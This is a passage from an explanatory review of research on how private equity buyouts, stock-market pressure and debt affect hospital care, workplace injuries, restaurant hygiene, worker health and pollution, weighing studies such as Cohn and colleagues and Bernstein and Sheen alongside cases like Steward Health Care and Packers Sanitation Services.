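An earlier study by Bruch, Gondi and Song (2020), summarised by Cerullo and colleagues, also found modest improvements in hospitals' quality scores for heart attacks and pneumonia. Bruch and Song later co-wrote both of the unfavourable studies, so the disagreement is hard to attribute to researchers' preconceptions about private equity.

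*Private Equity in the Hospital Industry* (Gao, Sevilir and Kim, 2023) compares hospitals bought by private equity with similar ones for up to eight years after the deal. Total employment fell by 6% in the first four years and stayed near that level. The number of administrative workers fell by 17% and was 20% below its starting point by the end. The number of nurses, pharmacists and doctors also fell at first but recovered in years five to eight. Deaths and readmissions did not increase among patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia, but patients gave the hospitals lower satisfaction scores.

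To check that the funds had not picked hospitals that were already about to shrink, Gao and colleagues used changes in state rules that restrict companies without medical licences from employing doctors. When a state relaxed its rules, private equity bought more hospitals there. Administrative staff in the state's hospitals then fell by over 9%, with almost no change in medical staff. This is close to Jensen's prediction that owners would cut overheads and leave the useful work alone.

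The favourable and unfavourable results conflict less than they first appear to. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Cerullo and colleagues counted falls or infections, and Kannan and colleagues, who did, also found no clear rise in 30-day deaths among admitted patients. The study by Kannan and colleagues covers the first three years after a buyout, when Gao and colleagues found that medical staff were below their earlier numbers, so the extra complications could be limited to that period. Even then, a fund that sells after six years would have run the hospital with fewer medical staff for much of its ownership.

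The two sets of results conflict most over emergency departments. A hospital's total staffing may recover while one department remains understaffed, and nobody has yet tracked emergency deaths over the eight years that Gao and colleagues studied.

### For-profit hospitals in general

Some of these effects may come from the profit motive and have little to do with private equity. Gao and colleagues tested this by looking at hospitals that other for-profit companies bought. Those buyers cut medical staff and kept their administrators, and patient satisfaction also fell. This suggests that private equity firms made safer cuts than other for-profit buyers did.

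The gap between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals is much larger. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* (McHugh, Lasater and colleagues, 2026) compared 143 for-profit with 798 nonprofit hospitals in ten states, using 2024 records of 1.17 million Medicare admissions and a survey of 17,368 nurses. After adjustment for how ill patients were, surgical patients at the for-profit hospitals were 0.48 percentage points more likely to die within 30 days, and medical patients were 1.13 points more likely.

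In the survey, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said their workload was unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofits. McHugh and colleagues estimated how much worse staffing was at for-profit hospitals and how much deaths varied with staffing among otherwise similar hospitals. Together, these estimates imply that staffing accounts for 0.22 points of the 0.48-point mortality gap for surgical patients (45%) and 0.45 points of the 1.13-point gap for medical patients (40%). The for-profit hospitals could apparently afford more nurses, as their average operating margin was 6.9% while the nonprofits lost money.

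The study compares different hospitals at one time and does not follow any hospital through a change of owner. For-profit hospitals could differ in the quality of their doctors or buildings, and a moderate unmeasured difference of this kind would eliminate the share attributed to staffing. Studies of hospitals that converted to for-profit status have found little change in deaths. One that Cerullo and colleagues cite covered 237 conversions between 2003 and 2010. McHugh and colleagues reply that their larger gap probably reflects long-standing staffing habits, which a change of owner would not quickly alter. If they are right, the figures of 0.48 and 1.13 points do not reliably predict what happens when a hospital is sold.

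Nor does the study say anything about private equity in particular, because it puts all for-profit owners in one group.

### Selling the hospital's buildings

None of these studies could measure how much debt or rent each buyout left hospitals owing, but a few well-documented failures provide more information about this. Steward Health Care began in November 2010, when the private equity firm Cerberus bought six nonprofit hospitals in Massachusetts. The state's attorney general approved the deal on condition that Steward spend $400m on capital projects, keep the hospitals open and accept five years of monitoring. According to *The Steward Health Care Report*, from Senator Markey's office, the monitoring ended in 2015. Less than a year later, Steward began selling its hospitals' land and buildings to Medical Properties Trust, a company that owns and rents out hospital property.

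In a sale and leaseback, a company sells its property and rents it back, as ManorCare did with its nursing homes. Suppose a hospital that owns its building earns $10m a year. It sells the building to a landlord for $100m and leases it back for $8m a year, which leaves it with $2m a year. If its earnings before rent fall to $6m in a bad year, it loses $2m. If it had kept the building, it would still have had $6m to spend on staff or equipment.

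Whether this is reckless depends on where the $100m goes. If it pays off loans that cost $8m a year in interest, the hospital is no worse off. If the owner takes it as a dividend or spends it on other hospitals, this hospital has to pay rent without having received the money from the sale. The hospital typically also pays for repairs, taxes and utilities, so it has a version of the problem Myers described, because it would bear the full cost of a new roof that ends up belonging to the landlord.

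Steward used the money to expand to more than 30 hospitals, and Markey's office says Steward's executives and Cerberus also took profits from the deals. Steward filed for bankruptcy in May 2024. Between 2014 and 2024 it closed eight hospitals, eliminating about 1,533 beds. Workers described missing equipment and chronic understaffing.

The report's statistics on patient care are less persuasive than its account of the finances. They mostly compare selected Steward hospitals with national averages, without the matching that the academic studies use. One of its key findings is that more than half of Steward's hospitals ranked in the bottom half nationally for patient outcomes, which would also be true of many ordinary chains. Cerberus maintains that its "long-term investment made it possible for Steward to continue to serve its communities." Markey's office says the bankruptcy contradicts this.

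In January 2025 the Senate Budget Committee's *Profits Over Patients*, which drew on more than a million pages of documents, described similar dealings at two other companies. Prospect Medical Holdings paid its investors $645m, of which $424m went to shareholders of the private equity firm Leonard Green, according to The Fiscal Times' *Bipartisan Senate Report Slams Private Equity Involvement in Healthcare* (2025). Prospect also borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars and later defaulted on the debt.

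The other case was a hospital in Ottumwa, Iowa. Its operator, Lifepoint, belongs to a fund managed by Apollo, and its landlord is again Medical Properties Trust. Medical Economics' *Private equity investors put profits over patients according to new Senate report* explains that the committee linked a drop in patient numbers to long emergency waits and a shortage of staff. The purchase agreement committed the operators to "strive" for above-average patient satisfaction. The scores were below average, but a promise to strive is very hard to enforce. The investment firms disagreed with the committee's conclusions.

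Senators tend to investigate hospitals that are already in trouble, so these cases cannot show how often buyouts end this way. Gao and colleagues studied a broader sample and found that hospitals bought by private equity were no more likely than similar hospitals to close over the following eight years.

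## Workplace injuries and restaurant hygiene after buyouts

When a warehouse worker falls off a ladder, the employer bears part of the cost. Work stops, insurance premiums rise, regulators may impose a fine, and other workers may want higher pay for a dangerous job. A nursing home that gives poor care risks much less of its revenue. An owner who cares only about profit therefore has more reason to protect warehouse workers than nursing home patients. Studies of buyouts outside healthcare have mostly found that safety improved or stayed the same.

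### Injuries at listed companies after buyouts

US employers covered by the workplace safety law must log every injury that needs more than first aid, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects these logs from a large sample of workplaces each year. Cohn and colleagues used them to study buyouts of listed companies between 1997 and 2007. They identified 13,452 workplaces at 244 of the purchased companies, but their main results cover only 395 workplaces at 114 companies. They included a workplace only if it had at least one log from the four years before the buyout and one from the four years after, and the Bureau surveys only a fraction of workplaces in any year. They also dropped workplaces with under 100 employees, where a single accident can greatly change the injury rate. They compared each remaining workplace with up to five of similar size in the same narrow industry that private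 equity had not bought.

Before the buyouts, the purchased workplaces had about 6.7 injuries a year per 100 workers, close to the rate at the comparison workplaces. Afterwards the rate fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 relative to the comparison group, the 11.1 to 15.0% fall mentioned earlier. That means 3.3 to 4.5 fewer injuries a year at an average purchased workplace, which had 448 employees. National injury rates were falling too, and the buyouts put these workplaces three or four years ahead of that trend.

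Little changed in the first year. The fall appeared in the second and lasted until at least the fourth, which is plausible if new routines take time to work. A fund that holds a company for six years would therefore see most of the benefit before it sold, unlike the five-year owner of the chemical plant in the earlier example.

The result holds up fairly well under different methods. The estimated fall is larger, at between 1.2 and 1.3 injuries per 100 workers, when the purchased workplaces are compared only with those of other listed companies. Serious injuries, which lead to time off or lighter duties, fell by 7.0 to 12.9%, although one of the three estimates is only marginally significant.

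These are mostly everyday injuries. In 2014, sprains, strains and tears made up 37% of US injuries that kept people off work for at least a day, while fires and explosions caused 0.1%. A lower injury rate is therefore little evidence of better process safety. The estimated fall was similar in manufacturing, transport, trade and services, but it was statistically significant only in trade and services. This makes the evidence weaker for factories, where process safety matters more.

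### Underreporting, lost jobs and automation

Injury logs depend on workers reporting injuries and managers recording them, and a new owner who threatens jobs could discourage both. To check for this, Cohn and colleagues examined violations found only in surprise inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. Before the buyouts, inspectors found a violation on 60% of visits to the purchased companies and a serious one on 33%. After the buyouts, the chance of any violation fell by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to similar workplaces, and the chance of a serious one fell by 7 to 10 points.

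Inspectors make their own findings, so better-looking paperwork is unlikely to explain the whole fall in injuries. But this check has gaps. OSHA rarely inspected the same workplace twice, so the researchers mostly compared different workplaces before and after. They also left out planned inspections, and the remaining visits include many prompted by a complaint or an accident. Workers who are afraid to report an injury may also be afraid to complain to a regulator.

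In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues gave another reason to doubt that fear explains the results. Workers should be most afraid to report injuries where jobs are disappearing, but injury rates fell less at workplaces that cut staff. In the later version, injuries fell by about 1.5 per 100 workers at workplaces that did not shrink after the buyout and by only about 0.2 at those that shrank. The difference is only marginally significant, and there is no clear difference for serious injuries.

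Eliminating dangerous jobs does not seem to explain the fall in injuries. Employment at the purchased workplaces fell by about 13% relative to the comparison group, but the cuts were mainly at safer workplaces. The estimates imply that a workplace with no recorded injuries would lose about 22% of its jobs, one with an average injury rate would lose about 13%, and one with 15 injuries per 100 workers would lose none. This pattern is consistent with the funds mostly dismissing office staff, which should raise a factory's injury rate because the same injuries then occur among fewer people.

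Automation is harder to rule out. If machines had taken over the dangerous tasks, injuries should have fallen most in industries with a lot of routine work, which is easiest to automate or send abroad. Cohn and colleagues found no such pattern. But their data don't cover individual jobs, so a workplace could have swapped dangerous jobs for safer ones without the researchers noticing. Executives they interviewed described smaller changes, such as rearranging work so people handled each item fewer times.

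The test also provides little evidence about local contractors. If a company hires a contractor to clean its machines at night and the contractor supervises the cleaners, the company no longer logs their injuries, although the work is just as dangerous. Cleaning is not especially routine in the economists' sense and cannot be sent abroad, so an industry's share of routine work would not show whether companies had outsourced it.

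### Debt, stock analysts and earlier ownership

Of the theories in the first section, Shavell's and Myers's predict smaller safety gains after buyouts that added more debt. Cohn and colleagues found no clear relationship between added debt and the change in injuries of all kinds, but the reduction in serious injuries was smaller when debt rose more. This is consistent with separate evidence that injury rates at listed companies rise with debt. The estimate implies that adding debt equal to half the company's assets would shrink the reduction by about 0.5 serious injuries per 100 workers, enough to cancel the average improvement. But this result is significant only at the 10% level, and the researchers had data on the new debt for only about a third of the buyouts.

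Stein's model predicts the largest gains at companies that had been under the most pressure from the stock market, and the results fit this better. Injuries fell by about 1.7 per 100 workers at companies that more than 13 stock analysts had followed, and by about 0.3 at the others. They also fell further where fast-trading institutional investors had held more of the shares. The estimated extra fall is about 0.8 per 100 workers where such investors had held half of all institutional holdings rather than none. The fall was also larger at companies whose accounts suggested that they had inflated their profits before the buyout.

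The 2018 draft featured this idea prominently in its abstract. The 2020 version omits it there, and the researchers call any conclusions about short-termism "speculative." Analysts tend to follow large companies, and accounts that appear to overstate profits may simply reflect a business's growth. Some executives did tell the researchers that private equity had given them more time. A former executive at Welsh, Carson, Anderson & Stowe, a buyout firm, said the firm sometimes planned for earnings to fall for two years while it invested, and added that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment." People who make their living from buyouts have an interest in describing them this way, although the delay before injuries fell is consistent with their account.

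If buyouts reduce injuries by taking companies off the stock market, buyouts of companies that were already private should reduce them less. The researchers found no fall in injuries at 108 workplaces of such companies. This is weak evidence on its own because the sample is small, and the estimate is also compatible with a fall of about 0.8 injuries per 100 workers, as large as some of the estimates for listed companies. The direct comparison between the two groups is more informative. Injuries per 100 workers fell by 0.9 to 1.2 more at formerly listed companies than at already private ones, and the difference is at least marginally significant in every version of the analysis. Other differences between listed and private companies could still explain it. The main result also covers only buyouts of listed companies, which were the less common kind, with 285 in the researchers' initial sample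 compared with 547 buyouts of private companies.

The evidence is mixed for Jensen's explanation that a concentrated owner supervises the company more closely. Injuries fell no further in buyouts where the fund put its own executives on the board or replaced the chair than in other buyouts. Where the company got a new chief executive, the estimate shows no fall. The 2018 draft suggests that a change of chief executive may disrupt daily operations. But executives at several companies said that the new owners collected much more information about daily operations and used it to hold managers accountable. At Garden Ridge Pottery, a retailer, a partner from the private equity firm worked shifts in several low-paid jobs to learn how the stores ran. Supervision of this kind could reduce injuries without any change to the board.

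Funds may profit from safer workplaces. Companies whose injury rates fell more were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a fund to sell. That relationship is only marginally significant, and good management could explain both the larger fall in injuries and the return to the market.

### Restaurants and their franchised twins

Cohn and colleagues had no instrument like the distance to a nursing home, so selection could still explain their results. Restaurants allow a better test of whether the owner is responsible. *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts* (Bernstein and Sheen, 2016) used health inspections to study restaurants after private equity bought the chain.

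The inspection data come from Florida, which applies the same criteria statewide. Inspectors arrive without warning, roughly twice a year, and check 58 practices, such as the temperature of stored food and the cleanliness of surfaces. They count a violation as critical if it is likely to contribute directly to contamination or illness. The 2014 draft by Bernstein and Sheen covers 2002 to 2012 and includes 94 chains that private equity firms bought, with about 3,700 restaurants in the state. The published version covers 118 chains and about 3,400 restaurants, according to *Private Equity and Restaurants*, a summary from Lundquist College, the business school where Sheen taught.

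After a buyout, violations fell steadily relative to competing restaurants in the same neighbourhood. Bernstein estimates an average reduction of 25% after four years, mostly in critical violations. Restaurants in the purchased chains averaged 3.8 critical violations per inspection, so a 25% reduction would mean about one fewer per inspection.

To find out whether the funds caused the improvement, the researchers looked at who owned each restaurant. Many chains own some of their restaurants and let independent businesses, called franchisees, run the rest with the same brand and menu. Headquarters can't control how a franchisee runs its kitchen beyond what the contract specifies, so a fund that buys the chain has much more say over the company-owned restaurants than the franchised ones.

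Suppose violations fall from 4 to 3 per visit at a chain's own restaurants and from 4 to 3.8 at its franchised ones. If the fund had just picked a chain that was about to improve, both groups should have improved by about the same amount. A chain-wide trend could explain 0.2 of the fall at the chain's own restaurants, the same as the fall at the franchised ones, and the remaining 0.8 is the estimated effect of the fund's control. Cohn and colleagues excluded companies that franchise from their study because a fund might have little influence over the franchisees.

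After the buyouts, company-owned restaurants improved much more than franchised ones. This comparison would still be misleading if chains had kept the restaurants that were easiest to improve, but the two groups had similar trends before the buyouts, which makes this less likely. Franchised restaurants near company-owned ones also became cleaner, perhaps because they had to compete with them. If so, the comparison understates the effect of the buyouts, because some of the franchised restaurants used as the control also benefited.

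Hygiene improved even though the number of employees per restaurant fell slightly. Bernstein and Sheen also found that menu prices fell relative to those of competitors. The improvement in hygiene was larger when the partners in charge of the deal had run businesses before, especially restaurants, than when they came from finance. Nursing homes showed nearly the opposite pattern, because the declines in ratings and staffing came mainly from homes that healthcare specialists owned. Expertise seems to help owners do whatever is profitable. For restaurant owners, that includes keeping the restaurant clean, since dirty restaurants get worse customer reviews and are more likely to close.

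The restaurant study counts hygiene violations, which are much less serious than disasters, and does not measure illness. Jin and Leslie (2003), however, linked fewer violations to fewer hospitalizations for food poisoning. The study also provides little evidence about debt. Bernstein and Sheen note that Matsa (2011) found worse product quality at firms that borrowed heavily, and suggest that buyouts may have changed since the deals he studied. The restaurant study is still the strongest evidence in this section that a private equity owner can itself make a business safer, because selection could explain the result only if it worked differently for two restaurants with the same name and menu.

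### Workers in the Netherlands and Sweden

Injury rates could fall while employees' health worsens if new owners make work more stressful. Garcia-Gomez, Maug and Obernberger (2025), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health*, studied this possibility in the Netherlands, where government data link people's jobs to their prescriptions. They followed 55,752 employees of 274 companies that private equity bought between 2007 and 2013. They matched each employee with a similar one at another company who was of the same sex, worked in the same industry and had the same record of taking antidepressants, heart medicines and digestive medicines.

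The two groups had nearly identical health from two years before the buyout to four years after. The sample is large enough to detect a substantial average effect, and other researchers have found that ordinary mergers harm employees' mental health. But prescriptions are a poor measure of safety, since a worker who cuts a hand or twists an ankle may never appear in the data. Most of the employees also worked at companies that were already private, and the American study found no fall in injuries at such companies either.

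By the fourth year after a buyout, employees of the purchased companies earned about €1,300 a year less than matched workers, or 3.7% of median earnings before the buyout. They earned less because they spent less time in work, not because their daily wages were lower. People who had been taking heart medicines lost an estimated further €2,500 a year, and those on antidepressants a further €2,000. Disability and retirement benefits replaced much of the lost income.

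These results suggest another explanation for the fall in injuries at American companies. If workers in poor health are also more likely to get hurt, a company that loses them will have fewer injuries without becoming safer. Cohn and colleagues had no data on individual workers and could not test this. They found that injuries fell least where employment shrank, which is evidence against this explanation. But a company can replace its less healthy workers without shrinking.

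Swedish research has concentrated on jobs and pay. Olsson and Tåg's *Private equity, layoffs, and job polarization* found that buyouts generally did not make workers more likely to become unemployed. But the risk doubled for workers at less productive firms if their jobs were routine or easy to move abroad. This is more direct evidence of automation and offshoring than the American study has, so it gives some reason to keep automation as a partial explanation for fewer injuries. Their later study, *Are Foreign Private Equity Buyouts Bad for Workers?* (2018), found that buyouts by Swedish funds increased unemployment by a fifth and reduced labour income by 7%, while buyouts by foreign funds had no effect.

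Neither Swedish study measured injuries. *From Wall Street to Work Floor* (Olsson and Tåg, 2023), a survey of the international research, concludes that there appears to be no evidence that buyouts harm workers' health, but it bases this on only two studies, the Dutch one and the American one. It also describes research on employee reviews on Glassdoor, in which job satisfaction fell after buyouts, mainly in deals with a lot of debt.

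### Packers Sanitation Services

Packers Sanitation Services, which cleans meat plants overnight and which Blackstone bought in 2018, shows how bad working conditions can be under private equity ownership. In February 2023 the US Department of Labor announced that Packers had employed at least 102 children, aged 13 to 17, in hazardous jobs at 13 plants in eight states. The children worked with dangerous chemicals and cleaned equipment such as the saws that cut up carcasses, and at least three were injured. Packers paid about $1.5m in penalties, or $15,138 per child, the legal maximum.

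A penalty of that size may not deter an employer who does not expect to be caught. If the chance of being caught were one in ten, the expected penalty would be about $1,500 per child, not counting lost customers or damage to the company's reputation.

The case counts against the argument that concentrated owners notice danger sooner, because the violations occurred across eight states while Blackstone owned the company. But the case can't show that the buyout caused them. That would require evidence on whether Packers employed children before 2018, and on how often similar cleaning companies with other owners did. Like the Senate's hospital cases, the case also can't show how common such failures are.

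The Packers case also does not contradict the studies of injuries and restaurants. Cohn and colleagues studied deals up to 2007, and their main result concerns listed companies, but Packers was not listed. Most of what was wrong at Packers would not have appeared in injury logs either, because a 13-year-old who cleans a saw all night without an accident is not recorded as an injury. Even among the companies studied, an average fall in injuries of 11 to 15% is consistent with some having become much more dangerous.

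## Workplace injuries under stock-market and debt pressure

After buyouts, injuries fell most at companies that many stock analysts had followed, so pressure from the stock market may have been making those workplaces more dangerous. Other researchers have looked for signs of that pressure at companies that stayed listed.

### From the forecast to the factory floor

Analysts forecast how much a listed company will earn per share, and the company's share price can fall sharply if it misses the forecast even slightly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent per share below the forecast.

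Suppose a manufacturer with 100 million shares is on course to miss its profit forecast by one cent per share. Ignoring tax, it needs another $1m by the end of the quarter, so head office asks each of its 20 plants to find $50,000. A plant manager can postpone a training course or keep using worn parts. The manager can also speed up the line and ask for overtime to ship more goods before the quarter ends. Tired workers make more mistakes, and workers in a hurry skip precautions. Many plants, for example, forbid using a faulty machine until it is properly repaired, and following that rule reduces output.

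As in Stein's model, investors are unlikely to notice cuts to safety spending. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, report that companies do not generally track how much they spend on safety.

### Companies that just meet the forecast

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Companies that only just reach a forecast are more likely to have strained to do so. According to OHS Insider, the data cover 2002 to 2011, and about one in 24 workers was injured at the companies that met or just beat forecasts, against one in 27 at the others. The difference is about 12%, or roughly five injuries per 1,000 workers. After adjustment for other differences between the companies, it is 5 to 15%.

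Among companies that narrowly met earnings forecasts, injuries were more common where workloads had risen and where managers had made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight. This is consistent with the plant manager example, although company accounts don't list safety spending separately.

The comparison is only suggestive, because companies were not randomly assigned to hit their forecasts. A surge of orders could cause overtime and injuries and also bring in enough profit to reach the target, even if no manager was thinking about analysts. But some companies probably strained to reach their targets and still fell short, and including them in the comparison group would make the gap look smaller than it is.

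The gap was smaller in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Caskey and Ozel, summarising their work on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, attribute this to managers paying more attention to safety when injuries have an obvious cost. The pattern doesn't rule out the surge of orders as an explanation for the gap, since a union could also limit overtime in a busy year.

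Analyst coverage may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies followed by more analysts, and managers there were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. This counts against the idea that analysts' attention makes workplaces dangerous. Both findings could be right if more analysts bring closer scrutiny, while managers are tempted to cut corners when a forecast is only just within reach.

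### Short sellers and activist investors

A short seller makes money when a share price falls. The seller borrows a share, sells it, and later buys one to give back. Selling at $50 and buying at $40 earns the seller $10, minus fees, while buying at $60 loses $10. Managers who worry about short sellers may try to keep current profits high so that the share price does not fall.

An American rule dating from 1938 stopped short sellers from selling below the previous price. From May 2005 to July 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, suspended this rule and a similar one for a randomly chosen third of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares. These companies should therefore have differed from the rest only by chance. None of the other studies in this section has the advantage of random selection.

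Qian, Crilly and colleagues (2023), in *Short-selling pressure and workplace safety*, used as a natural experiment an SEC trial that lifted a short-selling rule for some companies. They concluded that pressure from short sellers caused more injuries. How strongly companies reacted depended on their analysts, shareholders, employees and managers. *Capital market frictions and human capital investment* used the same trial and also found more injuries at the companies freed from the rule. The increase was smaller where employees had more bargaining power.

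Random assignment helps only if the change mattered to the companies, and *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* (Black, Desai and colleagues, 2024) gives good reasons to think it didn't. The old rule delayed short sales by minutes, which hardly matters to someone betting on a company's long-term decline. Lifting it did not increase the number of shares that investors had sold short and not yet bought back, or lower share prices. Managers might still have feared the change, but Black and colleagues found no sign in the business press or in letters to the SEC that any of them objected.

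More than 60 papers have nevertheless reported that the trial changed how companies behaved, in areas from research spending to audit fees. When researchers test that many outcomes, some will look significant by chance. Black and colleagues re-examined four of the most prominent papers and found minimal support for their results. None of the four was about safety, so the injury findings could still be right. But the injury findings have the same missing link, and both studies rely on the same trial, so they don't independently confirm each other and deserve little weight for now.

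An activist investor buys a stake in a listed company and campaigns for changes, such as lower costs or the sale of a division. Shi, Xia and Meyer-Doyle (2022), in *Institutional Investor Activism and Employee Safety*, found more injuries and illness at companies that activists had targeted. They identified the campaigns from investors' SEC filings, as INSEAD Knowledge explains, and linked them to injury records. The effect was stronger when the activist or the company's board was not politically liberal.

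Activists often target companies they think are badly run, where injuries might have risen anyway. The result on activists' politics makes this a little less likely, unless conservative activists also pick different targets. If activists do cause injuries, that is a problem for Jensen's view that attentive owners improve a company, since activists also study it closely and push managers to cut waste. By contrast, injuries fell after private equity bought listed companies. The difference may arise because an activist's target still has to report to the stock market every quarter.

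### Debt and cash

Cohn and Wardlaw, who also worked on the buyout study, looked at injury records from 2002 to 2009 for 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 listed companies. About 7,900 of the workplaces appeared more than once, so the researchers could compare the same workplace in years when its parent company had more debt and years when it had less.

Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries the following year were 5.6% higher, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. Debt in earlier years predicted injuries but debt in later years did not, which is some evidence that the injuries weren't causing the borrowing. They warn against treating this as strong evidence of cause and effect. An older study they discuss, Filer and Golbe (2003), found fewer safety violations at companies with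 more debt, but it was small and did not follow the same companies over time.

Better evidence comes from three events that raised or lowered some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. The percentages in the table are again for a one-standard-deviation change, here a change in yearly cash flow equal to about 15% of a company's assets.

| Event | Workplaces compared | Estimated effect on injuries | Main weakness |
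|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax holiday, which cut the tax on profits brought home from abroad from 35% to 5.25% | Those of companies with foreign profits, and similar ones of companies without | 8.7% fewer with more cash | The two kinds of company may differ in unrecorded ways |
| Credit freeze of 2007–08 | Those of companies with a lot of debt due within a year, and others | 11.9% more with less cash | Injury trends already differed before the freeze |
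| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil companies, and similar ones of other companies | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 150 workplaces at 19 oil companies |

The events changed cash flow by only about a third as much, so the differences in injuries behind these figures were about 2 to 3%. The 11.9% also looks too high, because the coefficient that Cohn and Wardlaw quote for the credit freeze works out to about 9%. But the three events affected largely different companies, and the results for all three were in the same direction. An unrecorded difference between companies would have had to bias all three results that way.

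Injuries seem to cost shareholders money too. Cohn and Wardlaw very roughly estimate that each injury reduces a company's value by $99,000, through lost production, higher wages for dangerous work and other costs. If so, companies short of cash are giving up safety spending that would have paid for itself, much as Myers predicted for companies with too much debt.

If the link between debt and injuries held for buyouts, new debt equal to half a company's assets would raise injuries by about 13%. Other changes under the new owners would have had to outweigh that increase.

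Lenders can also apply pressure before a company runs out of money. Loan contracts contain covenants, such as a promise to keep debt below some multiple of earnings, and lenders gain the right to intervene when a company breaks one. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety got worse after such violations and attributes this to the cost cuts that lenders demanded. Lenders also lose money when there is an accident, but apparently that did not lead them to protect safety spending.

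### Listed and private coal mines

*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) gives reasons why going public could make a company safer or more dangerous. Listed companies have to disclose more, get more press attention, and can raise money more easily when cash is short. But their shareholders struggle to tell bad management from bad luck, so managers have a reason to keep profits up by neglecting safety. A private owner may also live near the workers and care what happens to them, while shareholders who own small pieces of many companies lose little from an accident at one of them.

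Gilje and Wittry tested this on 4,257 American coal mines, using safety violations from 1993 to 2018 and deaths from 1985 to 2018. They compared each mine before and after its ownership switched between private and publicly listed, usually because a listed company bought the mine or its owner sold shares to the public. This controls for lasting differences between mines, such as geology. Federal inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. They rate how likely each violation is to cause an accident.

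Under listed ownership, violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by 57%, with no clear change in those they thought more likely to cause one. The increase was largest for violations that could have the most severe consequences if an accident did happen. Miners also produced 13% more coal per hour, and violations rose mainly at the mines with the largest productivity gains. The increases in violations and productivity appeared only in years when coal prices were falling, when shareholders would find it hardest to tell whether managers were to blame for poor profits.

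The estimated increase in deaths is much larger and harder to believe. It is 0.097 per mine per year, or 440% of the average of 0.022. The average listed mine had only 0.044 deaths a year in total, less than half the estimated increase, so the estimate, which comes from mines that changed status, can't be right for listed mines in general. It is also imprecise, as its significance level implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.18. Per hour worked, listed mines as a group had about a quarter fewer deaths than private ones, although this comparison doesn't account for differences in the type of mine.

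Violations and deaths were not already rising in the two years before a mine's status changed, which counts against the idea that listed companies simply bought dangerous mines. Gilje and Wittry still describe their results as correlations. In a 2022 revision, they kept the finding that safety deteriorates but dropped "dramatically" from the abstract.

Liang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, found that workplace injuries were lower at listed companies than at comparable private ones. They attribute this to outside scrutiny. Regulators made more unscheduled visits to listed companies and fined them more heavily, and when a local newspaper closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones.

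Differences in inspection may explain some of the conflict between the two studies. Inspectors visit coal mines several times a year whoever owns them, so a stock-market listing adds less scrutiny there than at a warehouse that OSHA might never visit. The studies also measure different things. In the coal data, total injuries did not clearly change when a mine became listed, so a company could keep its everyday injury rate down and still take more risk of rare accidents.

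Disclosure seems to matter within mining as well. Christensen and colleagues (2017), cited by Gilje and Wittry, studied a law that made companies include mine safety records in their financial reports. The companies' mines became safer and less productive afterwards.

### Pressure and rare disasters

The evidence that a shortage of cash causes injuries is stronger than the evidence about the stock market. Three separate events support the link with cash. Studies of analysts and of stock-market listing conflict on the direction of the effect, and the randomised trial probably tested a rule that no longer mattered. However, the cash results cover only everyday injuries, and a company could cut spending on preventing sprains and on preventing explosions by very different amounts.

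The coal study comes closest to covering disasters, because it includes unlikely hazards and deaths. Cohn and Wardlaw also mention Nie and Zhao (2015), which found more deaths at Chinese coal mining companies with more debt. But most fatal accidents in the American data killed one miner, and the worst year at any mine in the sample had 13 deaths.

The sample leaves out the explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, which killed 29 miners in 2010. The mine belonged to Massey Energy, a listed company, but the regulator had recorded it as a joint venture, and Gilje and Wittry excluded joint ventures. Including it would have added 29 deaths from one mine in one year to the roughly 470 in the sample.

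## Factory pollution under public, private and buyout owners

Pollution mostly harms people who have no dealings with the factory. Neighbours can't take their business elsewhere, as restaurant customers can, or demand higher pay, as workers can. Economists call harm that a firm does to others without compensating them an externality. Regulators and courts largely determine how much of the damage the owner pays for. Pollution is therefore a good test of Shavell's argument that owners take less care when they won't have to pay for the damage.

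### Greenhouse gases from listed and private companies

*Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) compares greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016 at American companies that were publicly listed, owned by private equity firms, or private and independent. It uses facility records from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

Listed companies emitted the equivalent of 4.3m tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on average, and independent private ones 2.3m, but the listed companies emitted less per dollar of revenue. The comparison therefore depends on how researchers adjust for differences between companies. Independent private companies emitted 33% less than listed ones after Shive and Forster adjusted for revenue, total assets, debt, the share of assets in property and equipment, industry, state and year. In a second dataset,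 which covers only the largest emitters, the gap was 72%. When Shive and Forster compared individual facilities instead of whole companies, the gap was 8% in the first dataset and 77% in the second.

The gaps for other pollutants suggest that these figures reflect more than how careful owners are. Among the largest emitters, the estimate for sulphur dioxide implies that independent private companies released about 99% less than listed ones. Sulphur dioxide comes mainly from burning coal, and the adjustments don't include the fuel a plant burns, so a gap that large looks like a difference between coal plants and gas plants. Owners choose the fuel when they build or buy a plant, but that choice may predate the current owner by decades.

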